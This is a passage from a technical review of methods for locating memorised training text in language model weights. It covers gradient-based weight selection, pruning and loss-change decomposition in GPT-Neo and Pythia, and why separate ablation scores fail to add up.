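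The paper is inconsistent about how gradients in the lower layers differ for memorised paragraphs. In the abstract they are larger than those of non-memorised paragraphs, but in a figure caption they are lower. The most plausible reading, which fits the appendix, is that memorised paragraphs have smaller gradients overall but a larger share of the gradient in the lower layers, so the finding is about relative rather than absolute size.

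To find weights specific to memorised text, the group used the objective described earlier, which they adapted from the contrast in Maini and colleagues' search. For one memorised paragraph $x^M$ and a batch of non-memorised paragraphs $x^N$, they minimised

$$-L_{\text{mem}}(\theta;x^M)+D_{\text{KL}}\left(x^N;\theta,\theta_0\right)$$

The second term penalises departures from the predictions of the original weights $\theta_0$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The group combined the gradients from 50 memorised paragraphs and selected the 0.1% of weights whose combined gradients had the largest absolute values, at most about 125,000 weights. They then trained only those weights for ten steps.

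They measured success by counting how many tokens of the continuation matched before the first difference. For memorised paragraphs the count started at 50 and the aim was to bring it down to 0. For the others, the comparison was with the model's own original continuation, so the aim was to keep the count at 50. Stoehr and colleagues report these averages:

| Weights retrained | Memorised paragraphs | Other paragraphs |
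|---|---|---|
| All | 26.90 | 45.11 |
| The 0.1% with the largest gradients | 26.75 | 45.84 |
| A random 0.1% | 49.80 | 44.86 |

Retraining a thousandth of the weights therefore worked as well as retraining all of them, provided the weights were chosen by gradient. This shortened recitation, but the model still recited about 27 tokens on average before departing from the text. The count stops at the first difference, so it doesn't show whether the model returned to the passage afterwards.

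The last column is a less useful measure of collateral damage than it looks. Retraining random weights barely changed the memorised paragraphs, yet it changed the others slightly more than the targeted retraining did. Almost any small adjustment can probably change ordinary continuations easily, because several next tokens are often almost equally likely. The group's experiments with prompts support this explanation, since memorised continuations were on average harder to disrupt than ordinary ones when single tokens in the opening were replaced.

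The group also tried overwriting each memorised paragraph with a plausible alternative. The average match with the original text fell to 25.65 when they retrained all the weights, but only to 33.65 when they retrained the selected 0.1%. Retraining only the selected weights was clearly less effective, although the group describes the two methods as performing equally well.

The value matrix of head 2 in layer 1, counting from zero, stood out in the gradients with and without the contrast. This matrix determines what information the head copies from earlier tokens. The head's attention from the first generated token back to the opening was concentrated on rare tokens, with a correlation of −0.97 between attention and how common a token was in the corpus. Some of these tokens strongly affect recitation. In one newsletter sign-up notice, replacing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the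 continuation, cut the match by 45 tokens.

Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model might identify a paragraph by its set of rare words and use them to look up the rest. The idea is plausible, but the evidence for the head's role comes mostly from gradients and attention patterns. When the group instead swapped activations between runs on intact and altered openings, different components appeared important. The head may help the model recognise a paragraph without storing any of its text. All of these results come from one small model.

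Where the high-ranking weights are located also depends on the score and the data. *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection* (2025) ranks weights by a ratio of gradients on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors, and selects more of them from the feed-forward layers. But it also finds, as Stoehr and colleagues did, that retraining a well-chosen subset of weights works better than retraining all of them.

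### Why retraining is a weaker test than zeroing

Zeroing the weights that a ranking selects tests the ranking. Those weights should be necessary for reciting the passage, so zeroing them should stop the model from reciting it. If the ranking is poor, the model still recites the passage or stops working properly, as with the backdoors.

Retraining can give each selected weight any value, including one that works against the passage. In the earlier example, a model's margin in favour of the right token was the sum of two weights, 3 and 1. If the sum also included a third weight with a value of 0, zeroing that weight would change nothing. But it would have the same gradient as the other two, and training it alone could move it to −6. The margin would then be −2, and the right token's probability would fall from 98% to 12%. The passage would disappear from the output, but the two weights that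 supported it would keep their values, and setting the third weight back to 0 would restore the passage.

Retraining also recovers from errors in the original gradient, because it computes a new gradient at every step, whereas zeroing relies on a single ranking. Stoehr and colleagues used Adam, a standard training algorithm that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. A weight with a tiny gradient can therefore move a fair distance, which helps it leave the flat region where the first-order score is unreliable.

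Random weights failed in Stoehr and colleagues' experiment, which shows that the ranking contained useful information. But the researchers chose weights by the gradient of the same objective they then trained on. A small step in those weights changes the objective most, so one would expect them to do better than random weights over ten steps, regardless of where the model stored the text.

With a larger set of weights, the advantage over random selection can disappear. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning (methods that try to remove the influence of particular training data from a finished model), describes controlled experiments in which modifying randomly selected regions of a model worked equally well. This is compatible with the GPT-Neo result, because a small random sample may offer too few useful directions for ten steps of training, while a larger region usually contains enough weights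 to change the output.

A more direct test needs a model in which the location of the information is already known. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built such models by continuing to train OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They added invented personal details, such as phone numbers and driver's licences, and divided the invented people into six groups. Text about each group could update only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights, while ordinary text updated every weight. Three groups were chosen to be forgotten and the other three to be retained.

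Existing unlearning methods did well when judged by the models' answers, but the weights they changed overlapped poorly with those that held the details, and attacks designed to recover the details often worked. When Boglioni and colleagues restricted a simple gradient-based method to the correct weights, it removed the details more thoroughly and resisted the attacks better. Ordinary training doesn't confine facts to a random 5% of weights, so the exact results may not carry over to other models. But the experiment shows that retraining can suppress an answer while mostly missing the weights that hold it.

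### Pruning a model to recite less, or more

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Memorization in LLMs via Weight Pruning*, switch off some weights and leave the rest unchanged. Their method, which they describe as gradient-based pruning, gives each weight a trainable parameter $\theta_i$ between 0 and 1 that controls how likely the weight is to stay on. It trains all of these parameters together while the original weights stay frozen, rather than ranking weights by a fixed score.

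At each step, the method samples a soft gate for every weight,

$$m_i=\sigma\left(\frac{\log\theta_i+\gamma_i}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\gamma_i$ is random noise, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ controls how close the gates come to 0 or 1. The method rounds each gate to 0 or 1 when it runs the model, but computes gradients as though it had not rounded. As with the gates used in earlier pruning work, the gradient for a gate is the first-order score with its sign reversed, so training opens the gate of a weight whose score is positive. The difference from an ordinary ranking is that the method recomputes the score thousands of times, with many other weights already off.

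The objective has three parts. $L_c$ is the loss on ordinary web text, $L_m$ is the loss on memorised passages, and $R_s$ is a penalty that keeps the share of pruned weights near a target, which is 30% in the main experiments. To amplify recitation, the method minimises

$$L_c+\lambda_s R_s+\lambda_m L_m$$

where the two $\lambda$ values set the balance between the parts. To suppress recitation, it alternates between minimising $L_c+\lambda_s R_s$ and minimising $|\lambda_m L_m-t|$, which moves the memorisation loss towards a chosen threshold $t$. Simply maximising $L_m$ would be risky, because the loss has no upper limit and the optimiser could keep raising it at the expense of everything else.

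Ni and colleagues tested three GPT-Neo and three Pythia models. They trained the gates on 14,000 passages from a public benchmark of extractable text and measured recitation on another 1,000. Exact extraction is the share of passages that a model completes perfectly, and fractional extraction is the average share of tokens that match. The table gives fractional extraction:

| Model | Unpruned | Pruned, no memorisation term | Suppression | Amplification |
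|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.349 | 0.060 | 0.024 | 0.485 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.637 | 0.115 | 0.083 | 0.729 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.685 | 0.104 | 0.082 | 0.732 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.456 | 0.134 | 0.057 | 0.604 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.655 | 0.148 | 0.057 | 0.695 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.738 | 0.102 | 0.074 | 0.714 |

The abstract reports that the method can suppress fractional extraction by up to 89.3% and amplify exact extraction by 40.9%, both relative to the unpruned models. The suppression figure matches the average over the three GPT-Neo models, although the abstract says "up to", and the largest reduction for any one model is about 93%. The amplification figure is also a GPT-Neo average. Exact extraction rose from 0.172 to 0.289 in the smallest of those models and from 0.498 to 0.610 in the largest. In Pythia 2.8B it rose only from 0.494 to 0.510, and fractional extraction fell slightly.

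Comparing with unpruned models makes the suppression look more targeted than it was. Pruning for ordinary text alone, without the suppression term, cut fractional extraction by 71–86% and left exact extraction at 1.5% or less. For five of the six models, it also raised the loss on the test passages above the suppression term's target threshold, so it is unclear how much that term contributed. Gupta, Waghela and colleagues (2025) also report in *PRUNING AS A DEFENSE* that simple pruning reduces memorisation.

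Pruning that increases recitation is stronger evidence that the choice of weights matters, because pruning otherwise reduces it. When Ni and colleagues dropped the sparsity penalty for GPT-Neo 1.3B, the method switched off only about 0.3% of the weights, and exact extraction rose from 0.451 to 0.655. Some weights evidently suppress recitation, as a negative first-order score would predict. But the gates were not trained on the test passages, so these weights affect recitation in general and do not show where the model stores any particular passage.

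Suppressing memorised passages moderately reduces the general ability of the Pythia models. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 13% to 23%, for example from 20.1 to 23.1 in Pythia 2.8B. Pruning that model without the memorisation term raised perplexity by the same amount. On seven question-answering and reasoning tasks, the 1.4B model's average accuracy fell only from 48.6% to 48.0%, although its accuracy on one reading task dropped from 63.2% to 59.6%.

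The GPT-Neo perplexities are a poor guide to how much suppression harms the models. The unpruned 125M model has a perplexity of 1,365, which falls to 79 after suppression, and the unpruned 2.7B model has a higher perplexity than the unpruned 1.3B one. Switching off 30% of a model's weights should not improve it this much, so the unpruned figures probably reflect a problem with the evaluation.

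## Tracing each weight's contribution through training

In a finished model, the loss on a well-memorised passage has very small gradients, which makes the weights hard to score. Earlier in training the loss was much higher, and each update changed it. An alternative is to go back through those updates and divide the fall in the passage's loss among the weights that changed.

### Dividing up the fall in loss

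Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, developed this idea under the name loss change allocation. Write $\theta_t$ for the weights before update $t$. The method credits weight $i$ with

$$A_{t,i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}(\theta_t)\,\left(\theta_{t+1,i}-\theta_{t,i}\right)$$

which is the weight's gradient times the distance it moved. The first-order score has the same form, except that its step runs from the trained value to zero and never took place. A negative allocation means that the weight's movement lowered the loss, and a positive one means that it raised the loss. A weight that stays still gets zero however large its gradient is. Adding up a weight's allocations over all the updates gives its total for the whole of training.

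Each allocation assumes that the slope stays constant during the update, but in practice it changes. Lan and colleagues trained small image classifiers and compared the sum of all the allocations with the actual fall in loss. The first-order version overestimated the fall in every network, by 75% to more than 4,000%. They reduced the error to below 0.3% by taking a weighted average of the gradients at the start, middle and end of each update, and by splitting updates further where necessary.

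Training was very noisy at the level of single weights. In an average update, only 50–58% of the weights that had any effect moved in a direction that lowered the loss, and most weights alternated between helping and hurting. Many of these contributions therefore cancel when they are summed into a weight's total.

An early experiment with whole layers showed that a layer's total does not reliably predict the effect of freezing it. In a ResNet, the first layer's allocations added up to a rise in loss. Freezing that layer at its random starting values stopped it from hurting, but the other layers then helped less and the network performed no better. The last layer's allocations also added up to a rise in loss, and freezing that layer improved training.

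Lan and colleagues measured the loss on the whole training set, and *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) later applied the first-order version to translation. Studying memorisation requires the loss on a single passage instead. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) allocate loss changes example by example, because the average loss over a dataset can look smooth while the loss on some examples drops suddenly. They also replace single weights with arbitrary directions in weight space and add a second-order term.

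### Why the parts can add up exactly

The approximation error disappears if each weight's gradient is averaged over the whole update. Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025), in *ExPLAIND*, build their decomposition on this fact. Let $\Delta=\theta_{s+1}-\theta_s$ be one update, and imagine moving the weights along it in a straight line as $t$ runs from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the loss changes at the rate

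$$\frac{d}{dt}L(\theta_s+t\Delta)=\sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}(\theta_s+t\Delta)\,\Delta_i$$

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives the loss after the update minus the loss before it. On the right, each $\Delta_i$ is a constant and comes outside the integral:

$$L(\theta_{s+1})-L(\theta_s)=\sum_i \Phi_i\,\Delta_i,\qquad \Phi_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}(\theta_s+t\Delta)\,dt$$

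Here $\Phi_i$ is weight $i$'s average gradient along the update. The weights' contributions add up exactly to the change in loss over the update, however curved the loss is. Summed over all updates, they equal the loss at the end of training minus the loss at the start, because the intermediate losses cancel. This is integrated gradients with all the weights moving together, but each path now joins two sets of weights that the model actually had during training.

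In the two-weight model from earlier, the margin in favour of the right token is $w_1+w_2$ and the trained values are 3 and 1. Suppose a single large update brought the weights there from 2 and −2. The margin rose from 0 to 4, and the loss fell from 0.693 to 0.018, a drop of 0.675. Averaged over the update, the gradient for each weight is −0.169. The first weight moved by 1 and gets credit for 0.169 of the drop, while the second moved by 3 and gets credit for the remaining 0.506. Using only the gradient at the start of the update, −0.5, would give a drop of 2, which is impossible because the loss started at only 0.693.

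The decomposition reproduced only 74.8% of the answers of a small transformer trained on modular addition when the integral was approximated with 10 gradient samples per update, but all of them with 100 samples. The ExPLAIND paper also tests the method on EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion weights, using one simulated update at each of 37 saved checkpoints. The average change in loss was about −0.0006, and the parts together matched it to within 0.01%.

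A full decomposition needs the weights at every update and can take about as much computation as training the model. For a large language model, researchers have to settle for a sample of checkpoints.

### Sensitivity, update size and alignment

AdamW, the optimiser used for Pythia, combines the gradients from the current batch with a running average of earlier gradients, called the first moment. Like Adam, it then scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, tracked by a running average of squared gradients called the second moment. Weight decay also shrinks every weight slightly towards zero. Each update is the sum of the parts due to the current batch, earlier batches and weight decay, so each weight's contribution splits in the same way and the total stays exact.

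Let $u$ be the part of an update that comes from one training sequence, with its sign chosen so that the optimiser subtracts $u$ from the weights. Its effect on the loss of a passage is

$$-\sum_i\Phi_i u_i=-\|\Phi\|\,\|u\|\cos(\Phi,u)$$

The length $\|\Phi\|$ is the passage's sensitivity, or how much its loss changes when the weights move. The length $\|u\|$ is the size of that part of the update. The cosine is the alignment, which is positive when the update lowers the passage's loss and negative when it raises it. If the alignment is zero, even a large update leaves the loss unchanged.

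A training sequence can therefore have little effect on a passage either because it hardly moves the weights or because it moves them a long way in directions that don't matter to the passage. The same calculation works for one layer or one weight at a time.

### Repeated and rare passages in Pythia

To study memorisation, Eichin and colleagues applied the decomposition to six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion weights, focusing on the 1B model. For each model, they sampled 32 sequences of 64 tokens from each of four classes. "Recited" sequences are 32-extractable and occur more than five times in the training data. "Recollected" sequences are also extractable but occur at most five times. The two control classes are split by number of copies in the same way, but contain sequences that the finished model does not reproduce. They filtered out code and text with repeated substrings.

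They used 33 public checkpoints, most from the first 10,000 steps of training. At each checkpoint they built a batch of 1,024 training sequences, added the sampled passages and calculated a single update. The results therefore estimate what a passage would have contributed if it had appeared at that point in training, rather than tracing its actual appearances.

The public checkpoints lack the optimiser's internal state, so the simulation leaves out the first moment and estimates the second from 256 other sequences. Eichin and colleagues calculate that this estimate causes an error of about 4% in the update if gradient noise is normally distributed, and less than 10% if its tails are considerably heavier. Leaving out the first moment is a bigger departure, because with Pythia's settings earlier gradients have 90% of the weight in each update and the current batch has only 10%. The parts sum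 exactly to the change in loss from the simulated updates, apart from error in sampling the integral, but they do not add up to the fall in loss in the actual training. The group acknowledges that leaving out the first moment and estimating the second could both bias the results.

In the 1B model, memorisation began within the first 1% of training. The loss on recited sequences separated from the loss on the controls by step 256, and the loss on recollected sequences did so by step 1,000. By step 10,000, the model's top prediction was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in memorised sequences, almost double the share for the controls. Its performance on basic grammar levelled off at around the same time, so the model was memorising sequences while it was still learning ordinary English.

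The classes differed most clearly in alignment, measured as the cosine between a sequence's average gradient and its own part of the update. The cosine was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited sequences, around 0.25 for recollected ones and around 0.18 for both control classes. Even a sequence's own part of the update is not perfectly aligned with its average gradient, because the optimiser rescales each weight's gradient separately and the gradient changes as the rest of the batch moves the weights.

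From step 256 onwards, updates from the other text in the batch increasingly opposed those from the recited sequences, so learning the other text tended to raise the loss on these sequences. For recollected sequences, the alignment between the two stayed near zero. Eichin and colleagues conclude that a recited passage needs many copies because other text keeps weakening the model's memory of it and each new copy restores that memory. A rare passage can stay memorised without repeated copies if other updates hardly affect it.

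Other work fits this account. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, found that gradients from different tokens become strongly opposed early in training, so improving the model on some text makes it worse on other text. The two studies share an author, so they are not fully independent. *Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* reports that memorisation in OLMo-2 13B increases with repetition and has a strong recency bias, which is expected if models forget passages they have not seen for a while.

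Still, Eichin and colleagues did not test whether a model trained on fewer copies of the recited passages would forget them. Part of the contrast may also come from selection, because a rare passage counts as recollected only if the finished model can still reproduce it. The class therefore leaves out every rare passage that later training erased.

Recited sequences had the smallest updates of the four classes but the highest sensitivity, which looks odd given the flat gradients described earlier. The small updates make sense, because a sequence's part of the update depends on its gradient at the starting weights. But sensitivity averages the gradient over the whole update, during which the rest of the batch may push the model out of the flat region. The optimiser's rescaling could also contribute to the difference.

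The decomposition also helped predict which sequences the finished model would memorise. At step 10,000, a linear classifier correctly predicted the outcome for 84.4% of the 128 sequences using only their current loss, and for 90.6% when it also used sensitivity, update size and alignment. This gain amounts to eight sequences, so its exact size is uncertain. In the 6.9B model the improvement was larger, from 77.3% to 88.3%.

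Memorised sequences were most sensitive to changes in the lower layers, where their alignment with their own updates was also highest. Feed-forward layers contributed more to this alignment than any other layer type. Weight decay and training on other text damaged recited sequences, and this damage was concentrated in the lowest four layers of the 1B model. Both did less damage in larger models, which may help explain why larger models memorise more.

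### Why the input embeddings misled the ranking

To test whether the decomposition had located the memorised text, Eichin and colleagues scored each weight by how much its movement had lowered the loss on the 64 memorised sequences when those sequences appeared in the simulated batches. They summed these reductions over all checkpoints up to a chosen step. They then set the highest-scoring weights to zero in the finished model, counted how many of the memorised sequences were still 32-extractable and measured the loss on the control sequences.

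The first version of this test failed. The ranking strongly favoured the input embeddings, the table that gives the model a starting vector for each token. As the group zeroed more of these weights, the loss on the control sequences got worse as memorisation fell. The group concluded that the high scores in the embeddings, and especially the large updates there, were an artefact of training rather than evidence that the embeddings stored the passages.

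The embeddings should have high scores, because training changed them the most and a weight's score is its average gradient multiplied by its movement. Many tokens are also rare, so their embeddings have small gradients in most batches and take relatively large steps when the token appears. The simulation may exaggerate these steps. If a token appears in none of the 256 sequences used to estimate the second moment, the estimate for its embedding is zero, and only a tiny constant in the denominator limits the step.

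But even an accurate score would not make the embeddings safe to delete. The model uses the same vector for a token wherever that token occurs, so zeroing part of it affects every text that contains the token. The ranking measures only how the vector's movement affected the memorised sequences, and leaves out how much worse the model would predict other text after the deletion.

More fundamentally, the decomposition compares the trained weights with their values before training, while ablation compares them with zero. The decomposition can therefore account exactly for training and still rank weights in the wrong order for ablation. In the two-weight example, it gives the second weight three times as much credit as the first because the second moved three times as far, but setting the second weight to zero raises the loss by only 0.030, compared with 0.295 for the first.

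Replacing a weight with its starting value does not fully solve the problem. Returning the second weight to −2 while the first stays at 3 raises the loss by 0.295, although the decomposition credits the second weight with 0.506. That credit comes from an update in which both weights moved, and changing only one of them produces a model that never occurred during training. An exact account of what training did to a weight therefore does not predict the effect of zeroing it.

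The ExPLAIND paper includes a case where similar scores were a useful guide to which weights to zero. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, Eichin, Du and their co-workers left the output layer intact and zeroed the lowest-scoring 70–99% of the other weights. The resulting network was about as accurate as one pruned by an established method that retrains the network as it goes. This is decent evidence that the low-scoring weights were dispensable for the task as a whole, but deleting a passage requires removing high-scoring weights without harming anything else. The paper also warns that the scores are not causal.

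The scores have a similar limitation when used to assign credit to training examples. On a task of telling cats from dogs, they correlated at only 0.06 with the results of retraining on subsets of the data. Two established methods did no better, at 0.05.

### Zeroing weights outside the embeddings

Eichin and colleagues had much more success after excluding the embeddings. In the 1B model, zeroing the top 0.02% of eligible weights, ranked by scores accumulated up to step 2,000, brought the number of extractable sequences close to zero. With scores from later in training, zeroing 0.002% was enough. The paper gives these amounts as the fractions 0.0002 and 0.00002. If about 800 million weights were eligible, they correspond to roughly 160,000 and 16,000 weights.

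The smaller ablations raised the loss on the control sequences by less than 0.1, which means perplexity rose by at most about 11%. Only the largest ablations broke the model's general behaviour. The researchers report similar results for the other models up to 2.8 billion weights. Replacing the selected weights with the average of their group worked about as well as zeroing them.

These results are impressive for such a small share of the weights, but they do not locate any individual passage. The ranking pools all 64 memorised sequences, so it may find weights that support recitation in general. Most of the selected weights were in attention layers, even though the feed-forward layers had the highest alignment as a group. This can happen because many small contributions from individual weights can give a feed-forward layer a large total.

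The appendix describes random sets of the same size as a baseline, but the discussion of the results does not compare them with the selected weights. Beating this baseline would be weak evidence anyway, since zeroing 16,000 random weights out of hundreds of millions would probably have little effect. A stronger control would match the selected weights for magnitude and layer, because zeroing a large weight is a bigger change than zeroing a small one, but the paper describes no such control. It also measures collateral damage on only 64 short control sequences, and the group says that the effect on other predictions remains unclear.

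Because attention layers were prominent, the group zeroed whole heads, one at a time, in the three attention layers where memorised sequences aligned most with each other. In the 1B model, removing the first head in the first layer left only five recited sequences and one recollected sequence extractable. Stoehr and colleagues similarly found an influential head near the bottom of GPT-Neo. The effect appeared in models with up to 1 billion weights but not in those with 1.4 billion or more. The group suggests that the mechanism in these larger models may be more refined and exist in several copies.

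Removing the head was less selective than zeroing the small sets of individual weights. It raised the control loss by about 0.25, and perplexity by about 28%. The exact-match test also magnifies small changes. If an ablation had a 7% chance of changing each of the 32 tokens independently, only about a tenth of the sequences would remain unchanged, which is close to the observed result. Fairly mild damage to the model's predictions could therefore produce much the same count, though the head may well have a special role in recitation.

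## Why separate scores do not add up

An ablation may zero 16,000 weights at once, but the ranking used to choose them usually scores each weight as though all the others will stay in place. The effects of removing weights separately often don't add up to the effect of removing them together, and their sum can be far too low or far too high.

### The loss after a joint removal

Let $S$ be a set of weights, and let $\Delta(S)$ be the rise in the memorisation loss when every weight in $S$ becomes zero. Expanding the loss to second order around the trained weights gives

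$$\Delta(S)\approx\sum_{i\in S}\left(-w_ig_i+\tfrac12w_i^2H_{ii}\right)+\sum_{\substack{i,j\in S\\ i<j}}w_iw_jH_{ij}$$

The first sum contains each weight's first-order score and a correction for its own curvature, taken from the diagonal of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The second sum has one term for every pair of weights in the set. The off-diagonal entry $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which the slope for weight $i$ changes as weight $j$ moves, so it describes how one weight's effect depends on another.

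The expansion is only an approximation, but the interaction has an exact definition, which is the effect of removing the weights together minus the sum of their separate effects:

$$I(S)=\Delta(S)-\sum_{i\in S}\Delta(\{i\})$$

If the interaction is positive, removing the weights together does more damage than the separate effects suggest. If it is negative, it does less.

For two weights and a smooth loss, there is also an exact formula:

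$$I(\{i,j\})=w_iw_j\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 H_{ij}\Big|_{w_i\to\alpha w_i,\;w_j\to\beta w_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

The integral is the average of $H_{ij}$ over a rectangle with the trained weights at one corner and both weights set to zero at the opposite corner. The second-order expansion replaces this average with the value at the trained weights. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) derives an identity of the same form for ablations in two different layers. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value from another input.

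### Two separate errors

The sum of first-order scores can differ from the true joint effect for two reasons:

$$\Delta(S)-\sum_{i\in S}s_i=\sum_{i\in S}\big(\Delta(\{i\})-s_i\big)+I(S)$$

The sum on the right is the total of the single-weight errors described earlier. Ablating each weight separately and measuring the loss would eliminate these errors but not the interaction, because all the other weights are present during each measurement.

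In the earlier model with weights of 3 and 1, the two first-order scores add up to 0.072, but removing both weights together raises the loss by 0.675, so the scores fall short by 0.603. Removing each weight separately and adding the two increases in loss gives 0.326. Exact single ablations therefore correct only 0.254 of the error, less than half. The other 0.349 comes from the interaction between the two weights.

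### Four small cases

The two weights in that model share a margin, $z=w_1+w_2$. The loss, $\ln(1+e^{-z})$, gets steeper as $z$ falls, so removing one weight means that removing the other raises the loss more than it would have alone. The interaction is positive for any two weights that push such a margin in the same direction.

The effect is much stronger when many weights contribute to the margin. Suppose ten weights of 1 give a margin of 10. Removing any one of them raises the loss by 0.000078, so the ten separate effects add up to 0.00078. Removing all ten raises the loss by 0.693, almost 900 times as much. A well-memorised passage could easily have this structure at many of its tokens, and then each weight would seem unimportant even if its effect were measured perfectly.

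Weights can also cancel each other out. Let a model's output be $a+b$, with $a=5$ and $b=-4$, and let the loss be $\tfrac12(1-a-b)^2$. The output is 1, which is the target, so the loss is zero. Removing $a$ changes the output to −4 and raises the loss to 12.5, while removing $b$ changes the output to 5 and raises the loss to 8. Removing both changes the output to 0 and raises the loss to only 0.5. The separate effects add up to 20.5, which is 41 times the joint effect, and the interaction is −20. Someone trying to delete a passage would therefore do more damage to it by removing only $a$ than by removing both weights, even though $b$ also has a high score on its own.

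A third possibility is that each weight is a backup for the other. Let the output be $\min(1,a+b)$ with $a=b=1$, and use the same squared loss, $\tfrac12(1-\text{output})^2$. Either weight alone is enough to bring the output to its maximum of 1, so removing one leaves the loss at 0, while removing both raises it to 0.5. Exact single ablation therefore gives $a$ and $b$ a score of 0, the same as a weight that has no effect.

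Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version of this in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. A perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, derivative and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant component, so no score computed from those quantities in the intact model can distinguish them. They also give a real example from GPT-2 small, where removing three attention heads together with their eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

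Finally, weights can act in series. Let the output be the product $ab$, again with $a=b=1$ and the squared loss. If either weight is zero, so is the output. Removing either weight alone therefore raises the loss by 0.5, and so does removing both, so adding the separate effects counts the same damage twice. Using activation patching, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found interactions of this sign in all 36 pairs they tested of certain attention heads and later heads that depend on their output.

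The table compares ways of estimating how much removing both weights increases the loss. The first-order scores are zero in the last three cases because the loss there is already at its minimum.

| Case | First-order scores, added | Exact single removals, added | Full second-order estimate | Actual joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared margin | 0.072 | 0.326 | 0.213 | 0.675 |
| Cancelling weights | 0 | 20.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
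| Backup weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Weights in series | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

Integrated gradients can detect the backups if its path shrinks both weights together. Each then gets a score of 0.25, because the output is below 1 during the second half of the path. But a researcher who doesn't know which weights are backups has to shrink many others too, and the scores then partly reflect the damage from shrinking those.

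### Optimal Brain Damage and the diagonal

Pruning researchers met the problem of joint effects long before anyone tried to locate memorised text. Around 1990, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, wrote down the full expansion and then made three simplifications. They assumed that training had reached a minimum, so the gradient was zero. They ignored terms beyond second order. They also ignored the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian, and described this as assuming that the effect of deleting several weights is the sum of the effects of deleting each one. What remains is a score for each weight,

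$$\tfrac12w_i^2H_{ii}$$

The off-diagonal entries were dropped to save computation. The network had about 2,600 weights, so the full Hessian had about 6.5 million entries, whereas computing the diagonal takes about as much work as computing a gradient.

Le Cun and colleagues tested whether the scores add up on a network that read handwritten digits. They deleted weights from the lowest score upwards and compared the actual rise in the loss with the sum of the scores. The two agreed well for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the weights, and then diverged. They attributed the divergence to off-diagonal terms, which matter disproportionately more as the number of deleted weights grows, and to higher-order terms, which matter more once the deletions reach larger weights.

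This is good evidence that adding scores works for moderate pruning, but much weaker evidence that it works for localisation. Localisation starts at the opposite end of the ranking, where the approximation may fail long before 30% of the weights are deleted.

### Optimal Brain Surgeon and compensation

Hassibi and Stork reported in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* that the Hessian was strongly non-diagonal in every problem they had examined. Many off-diagonal entries were comparable in size to the diagonal ones. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, keeps those entries and uses them to adjust the remaining weights after each deletion.

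To remove weight $q$, the method looks for the change in all the weights, $\delta$, that sets weight $q$ to zero at the lowest cost. It minimises $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$ subject to $\delta_q=-w_q$. The solution and its cost are

$$\delta=-\frac{w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}H^{-1}e_q,\qquad \text{cost}_q=\frac{w_q^2}{2[H^{-1}]_{qq}}$$

where $e_q$ has 1 in position $q$ and 0 elsewhere. The method deletes the weight with the lowest cost, applies the whole change $\delta$, recomputes the inverse Hessian and repeats. If the Hessian is diagonal, the other weights stay still and the cost is the same as in Optimal Brain Damage.

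With the cancelling weights, adjusting $b$ can compensate for removing $a$. Every entry of their Hessian is 1, so the matrix has no inverse. Hassibi and Stork avoid this problem by adding a small multiple of the identity matrix. As that multiple shrinks, the calculated increase in loss from removing $a$ approaches zero, and $b$, originally −4, is adjusted to a value that approaches 1. In the limit, the output is still 1 without $a$. Optimal Brain Damage would put the increase in loss at 12.5, which is correct if $b$ is held fixed.

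Hassibi and Stork's clearest test used a network with nine weights that had learned XOR, a function whose output is 1 only if its two inputs differ. In one trained network, Optimal Brain Damage and a method that removes the smallest weight each deleted a weight the network needed, and further training could not repair the damage. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a different weight and adjusted the rest to reach zero error. Across several starting points, it was the only method that always deleted a correct weight. On three small benchmark problems, networks it had pruned to 14, 15 and 4 weights matched the accuracy of networks with 58, 39 and 39.

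Compensation suits pruning, but it can work against deleting a passage. If the Hessian comes from the loss on the passage, the adjustment will tend to keep the passage in the model, as it kept the output at 1 in the cancelling example. A small increase in loss after the adjustment means that other weights can take over from the deleted one, which may still have been important in the original model.

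Computing the adjustment from ordinary text makes more sense, so that the remaining weights repair the collateral damage. But this is no longer a pure ablation, because the adjusted weights might restore or suppress the passage. The test is therefore weaker evidence of where the model originally stored the text.

Researchers still use the idea. *Thanos* (2025) includes the same derivation in a method for pruning language models, and *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) uses the off-diagonal entries to shift a deleted connection's contribution onto the remaining correlated inputs. Some versions apply the method to one layer at a time and measure the squared change in that layer's output instead of the model's loss. For a linear layer, this measure is exactly quadratic in the weights, so the formula holds even for large changes to the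 weights. But it leaves out interactions between layers, and many weights that act in series are likely to be in different layers.

### Choosing several weights together

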